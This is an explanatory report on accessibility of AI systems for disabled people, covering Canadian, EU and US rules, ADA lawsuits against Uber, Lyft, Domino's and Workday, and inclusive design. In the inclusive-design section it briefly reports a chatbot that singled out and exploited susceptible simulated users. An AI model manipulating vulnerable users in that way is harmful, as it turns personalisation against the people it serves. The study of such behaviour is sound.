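Clause 11.4.3 extends the choice of an alternative to clients, employees and others affected by a decision, so nobody would need to prove a disability to get one. But organisations often adopt AI because human decisions are slow and expensive, and providing a human alternative that is just as quick and cheap for the applicant may use up much of the saving. Perhaps for this reason, clause 12.11 specifies only "reasonable" timeliness, which is weaker than the standard's own definition of an equivalent alternative.

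### What process requirements can cover

Clause 12 sets out what organisations must do to meet these aims. Before an organisation uses an AI system that affects disabled people, it must pay disabled people or their organisations to test the system. It must also keep a public register of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers. Before it buys a system, neutral experts must verify conformity, which is stricter than accepting a vendor's own report. The contract must let the organisation halt or end the purchase if accessibility gets worse.

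Clause 12.13.3 comes close to a deployment gate. If a system deteriorates and no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria, the organisation must stop using it until the problem is fixed. Thresholds for unacceptable risk are to come from discussions with national disability organisations, so a threshold could in principle be a minimum score for each group.

Requirements like these cover output that no fixed list could anticipate. A paid tester who is blind would probably notice the advice about the hot pan, and the register would record complaints about answers that no auditor had sampled. But an organisation can complete every required task and still release a bad system. An auditor can verify that the organisation paid its testers, but it's much harder to verify that the testers found the worst problems, or that the organisation took them seriously.

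The Canadian approach also gives up some advantages of an ordinary accessibility standard. Measuring results separately for disabled users requires enough of them to test, and "comparably" is less clearly defined than a contrast ratio. A sensible buyer would use both kinds of requirement, with a technical list for the interface and processes for the rest.

Conformity to CAN-ASC-6.2 is voluntary, and Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce it. The agency can recommend its standards to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act. A buyer can also make a standard binding on a supplier by contract.

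### What European law requires

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers listed products, including computers, smartphones, e-readers and ticket machines, and listed services, including online shopping, consumer banking and e-books. AI chatbots aren't listed, but a chatbot that a bank's customers need in order to use their accounts is part of a listed service. The Act's general requirements are that people can perceive, operate and understand what a business offers, and that it works with assistive technology. The smallest service companies are exempt, and other businesses can argue that complying would be a disproportionate burden. Service providers may keep using some older equipment until 28 June 2030.

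The EU's AI Act relies on these existing rules. The provider of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits, must make it comply with the accessibility requirements in the European Accessibility Act and in an earlier directive on public-sector websites. The system's instructions must also state, where appropriate, how well it performs for the specific groups it is meant for. This is a limited form of disaggregated evaluation, but the Act sets no minimum level of performance for any group.

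Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of these high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Most general chatbots aren't high-risk. Their providers have a narrower duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, in a form that meets the applicable accessibility requirements.

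### The American rule and its postponement

On 20 April 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) postponed a rule that would make WCAG binding on state and local governments in the United States. The department had issued the rule two years earlier under title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The rule requires these governments' websites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at Level AA, including those they obtain through contracts, so a city can't avoid it by buying its chatbot from a supplier.

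| Government | Original deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Population of 50,000 or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller governments and special districts | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |

The department's main reason was that it had overestimated the staff and technology that governments would have. It had expected software to do more of the work, but found that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. Governments were also using generative AI to produce large amounts of new material that might be inaccessible. The evidence in the published notice is mostly letters from colleges, schools and officials, and includes one association's survey of 60 members. The notice does not measure how many governments were ready.

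The department also worried about lawsuits, since private citizens can sue under title II. It argued that the rule might not give governments fair notice, because the 2018 text of WCAG links to explanatory pages that the consortium can change at any time. This argument is fairly weak. The rule adopts the 2018 version, whose criteria are fixed, and the consortium treats the explanatory pages as guidance.

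The department's cost figures show where the delay's savings would come from. The figures are in billions of dollars over ten years, with future costs discounted by 7% a year.

| | Original deadlines | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 15.84 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 1.74 | 14.80 |
| Years 3 to 10 | 10.38 | 10.38 |
| Total | 27.96 | 25.19 |

The saving is about $2.8 billion. About $1.0 billion of it comes from paying the large initial cost a year later. The other $1.7 billion, more than 60% of the saving, comes from the running costs, because governments would pay to keep their websites accessible for one year less within the ten-year period.

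The Department of Justice couldn't estimate what disabled people would lose in that year, so its calculation includes only the savings. Its earlier analysis had found that even with the later deadlines, the rule would bring average net benefits of $1.3 billion a year. The rule therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and the dispute is about timing and who pays.

Disability organisations objected immediately. In a joint statement from the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD, 2026), more than 100 organisations replied that the department had considered the same concerns in 2024 and had already allowed two to three years to address them. They pointed out that blind and deafblind people still couldn't use some election websites, and that the delay raised costs for governments preparing for the original date.

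The National Federation of the Blind argued in its *Comments in response to the Interim Final Rule* (2026) that making new content accessible is cheap, and noted that the rule already has five exceptions, which cover much of the older material. A year's delay, it argued, would therefore let governments publish another year of inaccessible pages that somebody would have to repair later. This argument is persuasive for ordinary pages and forms, but less so for university mathematics and science materials, which a congressman had told the department still need human checking.

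The National Federation of the Blind argued the opposite of the department's position on lawsuits. Plaintiffs filed 3,117 website accessibility suits in federal courts in 2025 under title III of the ADA, which covers private businesses and has no web rule. Without a technical standard, the Federation argued, judges have to apply a general duty of effective communication, and governments can't know in advance what will satisfy them. The figure shows that people sue without a rule, but not whether a rule would reduce the number of suits, because it includes no comparison with businesses covered by one.

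The rule may still change before the new deadlines. In 2025 the department announced in the Federal Register that it planned to reconsider whether parts of the rule could be made cheaper, and it repeated when it postponed the deadlines that it might propose changes. If it proposes none and sees no reason for further delay, it expects to apply the rule on the new dates. In June, the Office of Advocacy, part of the federal Small Business Administration (SBA), argued in *Advocacy Recommends That DOJ Withdraw ADA Accessibility Rule for Small Governments* (2026) that the department had exceeded its legal authority and should withdraw the rule altogether.

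No proposed replacement seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In July the department published *State and Local Governments* (2026), a guide to the first steps in complying with the existing rule.

The Department of Health and Human Services also delayed a similar rule for organisations that receive its funding. The National Federation of the Blind sued over both delays on 21 May, and Disability Scoop's *Trump Administration Sued Over Delay Of Accessibility Rules* (2026) covers the suit. The Federation argues that the two departments unlawfully skipped the usual public consultation and that the delays were arbitrary (Jenkins and Vu, 2026). It has since asked the court to decide the case without a trial, and the suit was still pending on 10 November 2026.

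Whatever the court decides, title II already requires governments to make their online services accessible, as both the department and its critics accept. Until the new deadlines arrive, a blind resident who can't use a city's chatbot can still complain or sue, but has to rely on that general duty instead of a list of 50 criteria.

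## Enforcing each disabled person's right of access in court

That general duty is vaguer than a list, but it can cover barriers that no committee thought to list, and the person who meets a barrier can enforce the duty. A blind resident who sues over a city's chatbot has to show that it fails her and that the city could reasonably do something about it, but she doesn't have to prove that it fails blind people in general.

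In the United States, such rights come mainly from the ADA, which Congress passed in 1990. *Transportation Network Companies and Accessibility Under the ADA* (Wuellner, Baek and colleagues, 2023) lists the law's five parts, called titles. The examples in the table are invented.

| Title | Who must comply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Employers | Software that ranks job applicants |
| II | State and local governments | A county's benefits chatbot |
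| III | Businesses open to the public and private transport companies | A ride-hailing app |
| IV | Telephone companies | Automatic captions for deaf callers |
| V | Mixed provisions, including a ban on retaliation | Closing the account of a user who complained |

### What the ADA requires

The Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026) sets out the main duties under title III. A business must make a *reasonable modification* to its policies or practices when a disabled person needs one to use the service, unless it proves that the change would "fundamentally alter" what it offers. It can't charge disabled people extra for a modification or impose eligibility criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary. Title I gives employees and job applicants a similar right to "reasonable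 accommodation".

Suppose a bank's app checks customers' identity by asking them to turn their heads within five seconds, and a man with Parkinson's disease can't do it in time. He could ask for 20 seconds, or for an employee to check his identity instead. If the bank refused and he sued, he would have to show that his request was reasonable, and the bank could try to prove that granting it would defeat the security check.

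He wouldn't need to know how many other customers have Parkinson's disease. Individual rights are especially useful for atypical users because a right to a modification can protect just one person, whereas a worst-group metric works only if the group is large enough to measure, and an accessibility standard works only if somebody foresaw the problem. The man also knows better than any tester what would help him. The bank can't defend itself by showing that the check works for 99.9% of customers, because his claim is about his own access.

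People can often sue before a service has turned them away. Wuellner and colleagues describe several courts that rejected ride-hailing companies' argument that only people who had tried their apps could sue. Someone who already knows that a company has no cars for wheelchair users in their city doesn't have to request a ride before suing.

How much protection these rights give depends on how judges read them, and two Supreme Court cases point in rather different directions.

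### The same 14 days for everyone

*Alexander v. Choate* (1985) arose under an earlier law, section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Tennessee expected its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes, to cost $42 million more than its $388 million budget, so it planned to pay for only 14 days in hospital per patient each year, down from 20.

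The limit was the same for everyone, but disabled patients were far more likely to exceed it. In 1979–80, 27.4% of disabled hospital patients on Medicaid needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of other patients. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*, meaning that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limit. It assumed, without deciding, that section 504 covers some kinds of disparate impact, but held that the law guarantees only "meaningful access" to the benefit offered. The benefit was 14 days of hospital care, not adequate health care, and disabled patients could use those 14 days like anyone else. The Court also noted a finding that the limit would fully serve 95% of disabled people eligible for Medicaid. The limit looks much better by this measure than by the 27.4% figure because the 95% includes people who never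 went into hospital.

The patients had proposed replacing the annual limit with one for each stay, which would vary with the illness. The Court objected that Tennessee would then have to study how every such change affected disabled people, presumably separately for each type of disability. Blind patients, for example, used hospitals very little and might lose almost nothing. The Court considered this "virtually unworkable" and refused to read into the law a general duty of disaggregated evaluation.

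This objection is weaker for software because a developer can rerun a test on a new version overnight, while Tennessee would have had to commission a study. But the developer would still need test cases from each group, and these are often missing.

### One golfer's cart

Casey Martin was a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder in his right leg. Walking a course caused him severe pain and could have fractured his shin badly enough to require amputation. The PGA Tour required its players to walk, and it refused to review his medical records when he asked to use a cart.

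In *PGA Tour, Inc. v. Casey Martin* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled for Martin by seven votes to two. It held that the ADA requires an individual inquiry into whether the change is reasonable, whether this person needs it, and whether it would fundamentally alter the service. The PGA Tour accepted that a cart was reasonable and necessary for Martin, but argued that any exception to the walking rule would alter the competition because the rule was meant to tire the players.

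The Court said a change could fundamentally alter the game by affecting something essential, such as the size of the hole, or by giving the disabled player an advantage. Walking wasn't essential, since the PGA Tour allowed carts in its senior tournaments. A cart didn't give Martin an advantage, because the trial judge had found that he tired more with one than his competitors did on foot.

The Court observed that golfers who can walk, but with discomfort or difficulty, might not *need* a cart. This limit on the ruling matters for AI because many atypical users are in a similar position. Under this reasoning, someone with dyslexia who can read a chatbot's 900-word answer, but only slowly and with a headache, would have a weaker claim than someone who can't read it at all.

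### What the two cases mean for a rule set to the typical user

The cases conflict less than they first appear to. In *Choate*, the days in hospital were the benefit itself, and the patients wanted either more days or a different plan for everyone. In Martin's case, walking was only a condition of competing.

A chatbot might allow 20 free messages a day and end a session after 60 seconds without typing. A woman who types with a head switch would run into both limits. She sends her questions in fragments, so she uses up the messages quickly, and she can rarely finish a sentence within a minute. The message limit resembles Tennessee's 14-day limit and would probably survive a legal challenge. The time limit resembles the walking rule, so a court would be more likely to order an exception, especially if the limit exists only to free up computing power.

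The Supreme Court held in *Choate* that nobody may define a benefit in a way that effectively denies disabled people meaningful access to it. A company might still try to exploit the ruling by defining its product narrowly. The maker of a voice assistant, for example, might argue that it offers "a microphone and a speech model", which are equally available to everyone. Under the Court's rule, an assistant that never responds to a deaf man's voice would be hard to defend. The case is much closer if the assistant understands him 80% of the time and his neighbours 98% of the time.

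### Uber's two-minute threshold

The clearest example of an individual exception to a software rule comes from Uber. In April 2016 the company began charging riders in some cities for keeping a driver waiting, and later extended the fee nationwide. The fee started two minutes after the car arrived and continued until the trip began. Two minutes may be enough for most people, but a rider who has to fold a wheelchair or a blind rider trying to find the car may need longer.

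The Justice Department sued in November 2021. It alleged that Uber charged these riders even when it knew they were slow because of a disability, and that it should have modified the fee for them. The court refused Uber's request to dismiss the case. The two sides settled in July 2022, so no court decided whether the fee had broken the law.

Under the settlement, as the Justice Department described it, Uber agreed to waive the fee for riders who certify that they, or someone they often travel with, need more time because of a disability. More than 65,000 riders who had signed up for the waiver would receive credits worth double the waiting fees they had ever paid. Uber also agreed to pay $1,738,500 to more than a thousand riders who had complained, and $500,000 to others the department had identified.

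Uber kept the two-minute threshold and added an exception. Software can handle this easily, because one entry in a rider's account can switch the fee off permanently, so the rider doesn't have to argue about it again at pickup. The exception also cost far less than giving all riders more time, which would have left drivers waiting unpaid for people who were merely late.

But exceptions help only people who know about them and are willing to use them. A frail 85-year-old who doesn't consider herself disabled might keep paying the fee. Somebody who doesn't want to tell a taxi company about their health has to either do so or pay. Uber could have avoided some of this by testing the timer on slower riders before it introduced the fee. The settlement came more than six years after the first fees.

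The settlement was also temporary. Under the Justice Department's proposed court order (2022), the court could enforce it only until 15 July 2024. The Congressional Research Service reports that Uber still offered the waiver in April 2026, and Lyft, its main competitor, has a similar one.

### The wheelchair-vehicle trials

Riders who need a different kind of car have done much worse in court. A person in an electric wheelchair usually needs a van with a ramp or lift, which Uber and Lyft offer only in certain cities. The Congressional Research Service found three cases on this issue that went to trial, and the companies won all three.

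In the first, *Independent Living Resource Center San Francisco v. Lyft* (2021), wheelchair users wanted Lyft to provide a service in three California counties that was comparable to its ordinary one and met certain waiting times. The judge held that this was a "performance standard" and that plaintiffs have to propose a specific modification. They can't ask a court to make a company try changes until one works.

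The second trial, *Scott Crawford v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2022), took place in the same federal district court before a different judge. Three wheelchair users asked Uber to "turn on" its wheelchair service in New Orleans and in Jackson, Mississippi. They pointed to four methods that Uber already used elsewhere, such as bonuses for drivers and contracts with specialist companies.

This judge was more sympathetic. He accepted the request as concrete even though it left Uber to choose the method, just as a building's owner can choose what to make a ramp from. He also rejected Uber's argument that the service would fundamentally alter its business, since Uber already ran it in 11 cities. But he found the request unreasonable because of its likely cost.

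| | Cost per year | Cost per ride | Implied rides per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | $800,000 | about $400 | about 2,000 |
| Jackson | $550,000 | about $1,000 | about 550 |

That money would have put three vehicles on the road in each city for 16 hours a day on weekdays and 10 hours a day on weekends. The judge thought the estimate might well be inflated, because Uber had obtained it from a single company a few weeks before the trial. But the plaintiffs had to prove their request was reasonable, and they had no reliable figures of their own.

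The cost per ride looks high partly because the group is small. Uber's customers took about five million trips a year in New Orleans, so $800,000 comes to 16 cents a trip. The judge considered such a fee but had no evidence of how many customers Uber would lose if it raised its prices and its competitors didn't. This is a fair concern about one company acting alone, and also a reason to prefer a law that applies to all ride companies.

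The plaintiffs also argued that Uber's vehicle rules screened them out. Uber banned cars whose seats had been altered after manufacture, which is how most wheelchair vans are made. The judge agreed that the ban kept such vans off the platform. But there was evidence of fewer than ten in each city, so he concluded that the shortage of vans, not the ban, excluded the plaintiffs. An appeals court upheld the decision in October 2023 (Lamm, 2023, *9th Circ. Won't Revive Wheelchair Access Suit Against Uber*).

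In the third case, Harriet Lowell and a disability organisation sued Lyft in 2017, seeking wheelchair-accessible service everywhere it operates in the country. They lost in September 2024 and again on appeal on 27 August 2026. The appeals court reasoned that their proposed changes would not produce the service they wanted, and so "could not be found reasonable", as Mealey's reported in *2nd Circuit Affirms Ruling Dismissing ADA, State, City Law Claims Against Lyft* (2026). At the time, only nine cities had Lyft vehicles for people who can't fold their wheelchairs, according to News 12 (2026).

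None of these rulings means that such a claim must always fail, as the judge in *Crawford* said explicitly. But before the trial, he had warned the plaintiffs in an *Order Denying Motion in Limine* (2022) that a remedy meant to help many people could be harder to prove reasonable. A new service for a city is expensive, even if it benefits many more people than a waiver for one golfer, which costs almost nothing.

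### Why the ban on trial and error matters for AI

Developers improve AI models largely by trial and error, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their speech recogniser. A plaintiff with severe dysarthria who demanded an error rate below 15% would be asking for a performance standard. Under the Lyft ruling, that plaintiff would probably lose. To propose a specific change to the model instead, the plaintiff would need to know how the company trained it. Wuellner and colleagues make the same point about ride-hailing, where the company understands its own systems far better than a typical plaintiff could.

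The rule is defensible because a judge can't easily supervise open-ended research, and a company ordered to do it wouldn't know when it had done enough. But the Congressional Research Service notes that when a technology is new, the rule may make it hard for some plaintiffs to show that a workable solution exists. Often nobody has tried to find one in these cases.

The *Crawford* ruling partly gets round this problem. It lets a plaintiff point to methods that a company already uses, so someone suing over a speech recogniser could cite an existing setting that waits through long pauses, like the one Mei and colleagues found in Microsoft's service. They could also ask for a text box or a human agent. Because these requests are concrete and fairly cheap to meet, courts will probably order alternatives to a bad model more often than improvements to it.

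Many people may never have their case heard by a judge. Lyft's terms of service included an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions. In the first Lyft case, *Independent Living Resource Center San Francisco et al v. Lyft, Inc* (2020), the judge called these terms "the elephant in the room" when he refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of a wider group. An AI company with similar terms could keep most disputes private and deal with them one at a time.

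### The federal suits against Uber and Lyft

The government can bring cases that individuals can't afford. Under title III it can also seek damages, while private plaintiffs can usually obtain only an order to change the practice. On 11 September 2025 the Justice Department sued Uber again, alleging that Uber and its drivers routinely refuse riders with service dogs or folding wheelchairs, charge them improper cleaning and cancellation fees, and deny people with mobility disabilities the front seat when they need it. It is seeking $125 million for riders who had complained.

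One allegation concerns another rule designed around the typical user. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the complaint, Uber sometimes gives riders credits to make up for wrongful cancellation fees, but has capped them for some riders who ask too often. Such a cap could be a sensible defence against fraud if most honest riders rarely needed a credit, but a blind rider whom drivers keep refusing would have an honest reason to ask every week.

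On 5 March 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case. It rejected Uber's argument that, as a technology company, it falls outside title III, and held that the government had alleged enough facts to make Uber responsible for its drivers' conduct. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling isn't a finding that Uber discriminated.

The Justice Department (2026) brought a similar suit against Lyft on 9 November, seeking $53 million. The department alleges that Lyft receives thousands of complaints of disability discrimination a year and has failed to fix the problem. ABC News' *DOJ sues Lyft for allegedly discriminating against people with disabilities* (2026) describes the case of a legally blind man who said a driver refused his guide dog at an airport and drove away. He said Lyft followed up on his complaint only after he posted about it on social media, and then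 gave him a $10 credit. Lyft disagrees with the allegations and says that drivers who break its rules on service animals and folding wheelchairs can lose their accounts permanently.

Most of these allegations are about human drivers. With a driverless taxi, there would be no driver to refuse a guide dog out of dislike, but also none to fold a walker and put it in the boot. If driverless taxis replace human drivers, the legal argument may shift from whether a driver should have helped to whether the company must send someone to help.

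### Whether the ADA covers websites

Title III covers "places of public accommodation", and its examples are mostly physical, such as restaurants, theatres and golf courses. Courts disagree about whether a website or app counts as one.

Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued Domino's in 2016 because he couldn't order a pizza through its website or app with a screen reader. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the ADA applied to both because they connected customers to the company's physical restaurants. In *Guillermo Robles v. Domino's Pizza LLC* (2021), a lower court decided the case partly in his favour without a trial. Domino's had argued that he could order by phone, but he had twice given up after more than 45 minutes on hold. The judge didn't accept the phone line as an adequate substitute and ordered Domino's to make its website meet the web guidelines.

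Juan Carlos Gil, who is also blind, couldn't use the website of the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie to refill prescriptions or load coupons onto his loyalty card. He won at trial in 2017. In April 2021 the Eleventh Circuit, another appeals court, reversed that decision in *Gil v. Winn-Dixie*. It held that a website isn't a place of public accommodation. It also held that Winn-Dixie's site didn't prevent Gil from using the shops, since nobody could buy anything on it and he could still fill his prescriptions in person.

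Wuellner and colleagues cite the *Winn-Dixie* ruling as one side of a split between the appeals courts, but the Eleventh Circuit withdrew it in December 2021, after the original order against the company had expired. The ruling therefore no longer binds other courts. Appeals courts still disagree, though. The First and Seventh Circuits have read the law as covering some businesses with no physical premises, while the Ninth Circuit looks for a connection to a physical place.

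A pharmacy's chatbot would probably meet the Ninth Circuit's test, because it helps people use the pharmacy. A general chatbot whose maker has no shops or branches might not. This gap is large because the Ninth Circuit includes California, where many leading AI companies are based. A city's chatbot doesn't have to meet this test, because it falls under title II.

### AI hiring tools

Title I of the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to use tests or other selection criteria that screen out or tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are related to the job and necessary for the business. The rule covers video interviews as well as written tests. It is hard for applicants to enforce because someone rejected by software may never learn that a program scored the application, let alone what it measured.

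The best-known case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and been rejected every time. In July 2024 a federal judge let his disparate impact claims based on race, age and disability proceed, on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide.

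The May 2025 order didn't cover disability. A statistical case about disability would also be harder to build, because it is much easier to work out applicants' ages from their work histories than to learn which of them have depression. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminated, and the company denies that it did.

A complaint involving HireVue, which sells video interview software, relies less on statistics. The American Civil Liberties Union filed it with state and federal agencies in March 2025 on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. She alleges that Intuit refused her request for human captioning in an automated video interview, then rejected her with feedback advising her to practise "active listening". HireVue denies the claims and says that Intuit didn't use its AI assessment in that interview. Even if that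 is right, refusing to provide captions could be a separate violation, because an employer's duty to accommodate an applicant doesn't depend on whether a person or software scores the interview.

Federal policy has since moved away from disparate impact. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces title I, took down its guidance on AI hiring tools and disability. In April President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC then set out to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for federally funded programmes, though those rules covered race and national origin, not disability.

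An executive order can't repeal title I's ban on criteria that screen out disabled people, and applicants can still sue. But they have lost much of their help from an agency that can demand a company's records, which may be the only way to discover what a hiring tool measures. This change affects requests for individual accommodation less, because they don't require statistics about a group. The same administration brought the suits against Uber and Lyft, which rest mainly on refusals of service and requests for reasonable modifications.

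## Designing from the margins

A person gets an accommodation only after running into a barrier, asking for a change and perhaps suing for it, and the product often stays the same for everyone else. Some designers prefer to start with the people a product is most likely to exclude, so that fewer of them have to ask.

### One design for everybody

The American architect Ron Mace called his version of this idea *universal design*, which means making products and places that everyone can use, as far as possible, without adapting them. Hartley (2015) credits Mace with moving the discussion from legal requirements to designs that benefit everyone. For example, a ramp at the back of a town hall may satisfy the law, but a level front entrance is universal design because everyone uses the same door.

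Connell, Jones and colleagues (1997), in *The Principles of Universal Design*, turned the idea into seven principles. Mace was one of the ten authors.

| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Equitable use | People with diverse abilities can use the design, and it segregates nobody |
| Flexibility in use | It suits a wide range of preferences and abilities |
| Simple and intuitive use | It is easy to understand, whatever the user's experience, language skills or concentration |
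| Perceptible information | It gets the necessary information across, whatever the surroundings or the user's senses |
| Tolerance for error | Accidents and mistakes do little harm |
| Low physical effort | People can use it comfortably and without tiring |
| Size and space for approach and use | There is room to reach and use it, whatever the user's size, posture or mobility |

The second principle's four guidelines all make sense for a voice assistant. Users should have a choice of methods, so the assistant would accept typing as well as speech. It should suit either hand, so a phone app would put its main button within reach of either thumb. It should help users be accurate, for example by showing the command it recognized before it deletes anything. And it should adapt to the user's pace, which Microsoft's speech service failed to do when its default setting stopped transcribing during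 long pauses.

A tester could check these features without knowing anything about the users' disabilities, but an assistant with all four could still fail to understand someone with severe dysarthria. Connell and colleagues also intended the principles for evaluating existing products, though they set no pass marks and left designers to weigh usability against cost and engineering. The principles are therefore more useful to a design team than to someone deciding whether to release a product.

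### One design for each person

*Inclusive design*, as Jutta Treviranus and her Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto use the term, relies on software's ability to look different to different people. An architect has to compromise on one shared door, but a digital service can give each visitor a different door to the same place, as Treviranus puts it in *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design, Part One*. In *What is inclusive design?*, the centre calls this "one-size-fits-one" design.

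The centre gives the example of a blind person who doesn't read Braille and has enough sight left to find pictures helpful. An app with only a "blind mode" might replace the pictures with Braille. To serve this person well, the app would have to let them choose each feature separately.

Inclusive design is close to universal design, which already includes adapting to the user's pace. The centre describes inclusive design as universal design with a few distinctions. The biggest practical difference is that inclusive design teams expect the product to keep changing, while Mace defined universal design as avoiding the need for adaptation.

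Treviranus sets three conditions for personalisation. The adapted version must be part of the ordinary product, because a separate one costs more and soon stops working with everything else. The user must direct the adaptation and learn from it. The result must also fit the user's goal, which isn't always comfortable. A student who wants to learn algebra, for example, needs problems that are hard enough to learn from.

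The second condition may be the most important for AI. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained adapted very well to its simulated users, which is how it singled out the susceptible ones. If a model determines on its own what each person wants, personalisation can exploit atypical users.

Personalisation also reduces privacy. The Inclusive Design Research Centre warns that people may have to choose between revealing their needs to get support and keeping private information that others could misuse. Removing names doesn't help much if somebody's needs are unusual enough to identify them. Ten settings with three options each have 59,049 possible combinations, so a rare profile could easily belong to only one person in a town.

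### Why more data may not help outliers

Treviranus pictures people's needs as dots on a chart with many dimensions. In *The tyranny of the average*, published in University Affairs, she describes 80% of the dots as crowded into the central 20% of the space and the rest as scattered over the other 80%, which would make the middle 16 times as dense as the edge. She built the chart from decades of asking people what they need, but the split matches the popular 80/20 rule so closely that it's safer to treat it as an illustration than as a measurement.

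In this picture, people at the edge are far from each other as well as from the middle. A thousand disabled people added to a dataset might include one who steers a wheelchair with her feet, two who communicate by pointing at letters, and hundreds of others who have little in common with them, so they don't form a cluster of similar cases. Treviranus (2024) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* that disabled people "have no statistical power", and that a model would still favor the average if the training data represented them in proportion to their numbers.

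Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Suppose a chatbot fails 5% of people in general and 20% of deafblind people, and ten deafblind testers ask it one question each. On average, it will fail two of them. But even if the true rate for deafblind people were 5%, two or more of the ten would get a bad answer about 9% of the time. Two failures are therefore not significant at the usual 5% threshold, and a developer could dismiss them as anecdotal even though the chatbot fails deafblind people at four times the general rate.

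Verfassungsblog (2026) similarly concludes that representative training data may be practically impossible to obtain for some disabled subgroups, because they are small and vary a lot internally.

Treviranus goes too far when she writes that statistical findings are simply "wrong" for people at the edge, and so does the Canadian standard whose committee she chaired. Her practical advice, to use "small data" gathered from individuals in context, is better. Condado and Lobo used similar data, a few hundred recordings, to tune a speech recogniser to one man's voice.

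Treviranus's centre has also experimented with changing how models learn. In a method she nicknamed the "lawnmower of justice", the developers cut off the top of the bell curve, so that a case gains no further advantage from resembling thousands of others. For instance, if a dataset had 1,000 ordinary cases and 20 unusual ones, capping the ordinary ones at 100 would raise the unusual share from 2% to 17%. In *We Count*, Treviranus reports that systems like this adapt better to change and the unexpected, but she gives no figures and describes the model as a very early one.

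### The wheelchair in the crossing

Treviranus traces her alarm about AI to a 2015 test of driving software, which she describes most fully in her doctoral thesis, *The three dimensions of inclusive design* (2018). While planning a workshop for Ontario's transport ministry, she tested models meant to control automated vehicles at intersections. She showed them a three-dimensional recording of a friend with cerebral palsy who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, moving somewhat erratically. Passers-by misread the friend's movements too, and sometimes drag her back to the sidewalk she has just left.

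The simulated vehicles failed to recognise or predict her path and would have run her over. Some of the models were still early in their training, so the developers told Treviranus to come back once the models had been trained on more examples of wheelchair users. When she returned, the software made the same decision with greater confidence. In *We Count*, she explains that the new data had made the models confident that people in wheelchairs move forward.

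Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, shows how that could happen. If a model has seen *n* wheelchair users, all moving in the direction they faced, the rule puts the chance that the next one will do the same at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 92% after 10 people and 99.9% after 1,000. Treviranus's friend travels backwards, facing the sidewalk she has left, so the more of these people the model had seen, the surer it would be that she was leaving the road when she was rolling into it. Even if one of the 1,000 people had travelled backwards, the figure would still be 99.8%.

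The remaining 0.2% might be an accurate estimate. A careful driver would brake for a one-in-500 chance of hitting somebody, and would also watch which way that person was moving. So the fault could lie as much in how the software acts on a small risk as in the data. Treviranus accepts that developers could fix this case with explicit training, but she is more worried about the next person nobody thought to include.

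The test is poorly documented. Treviranus doesn't name the models or their developers, describe the data, or report how many times she ran the simulation. Her earlier article, *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), describes a friend who travels this way but doesn't mention a test. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which she co-wrote, also uses the friend as an example of somebody a car must recognise but doesn't mention the simulation.

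Other writers have since repeated the story. Moura (2022) calls it anecdotal evidence in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* and cites only a blog post by Treviranus. Nonprofit Quarterly then quotes Moura to support a much broader claim, that a car's sensors will register only people who move in an expected way. These retellings add no independent evidence. The story is a good reason to test today's cars with someone who travels backwards, but we can't infer from it how those cars would respond.

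### Who writes the test, and where it starts

The Inclusive Design Research Centre wants people who can't use the existing designs to guide the work from the beginning, including decisions about how to organise it. In evaluation, this means disabled people choose the questions and help decide what counts as a failure, as they did in the *DisaBench* workshops. In *Co-Designing Interactions between Pedestrians in Wheelchairs and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Asha, Smith and colleagues, one of whom uses a powered wheelchair, took this approach to study how wheelchair users decide when to cross in front of a driverless car.

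*The three dimensions of Inclusive Design* (2018) gives an example of what accessibility testing can miss. Treviranus visited a school whose "fully accessible" exams met every criterion in the web guidelines. A student demonstrated one using a single switch, the only control he could operate. Each question could take up to 30 selections on an on-screen keyboard, and each selection took several presses. Even at two presses per selection, a 40-question exam could take 2,400 presses. Operating the exam took far more mental effort than knowing the answers. If the student had helped write the accessibility criteria, they would probably have included the number of presses required.

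Treviranus also wants testers to start with the hardest cases. In 2017 she announced a "race to the edge", in which colleges and universities would write secret tests of unusual situations for machine learning developers to attempt. Secrecy keeps developers from training a model on the tests, and starting with the hardest cases exposes problems while the design is still easy to change.

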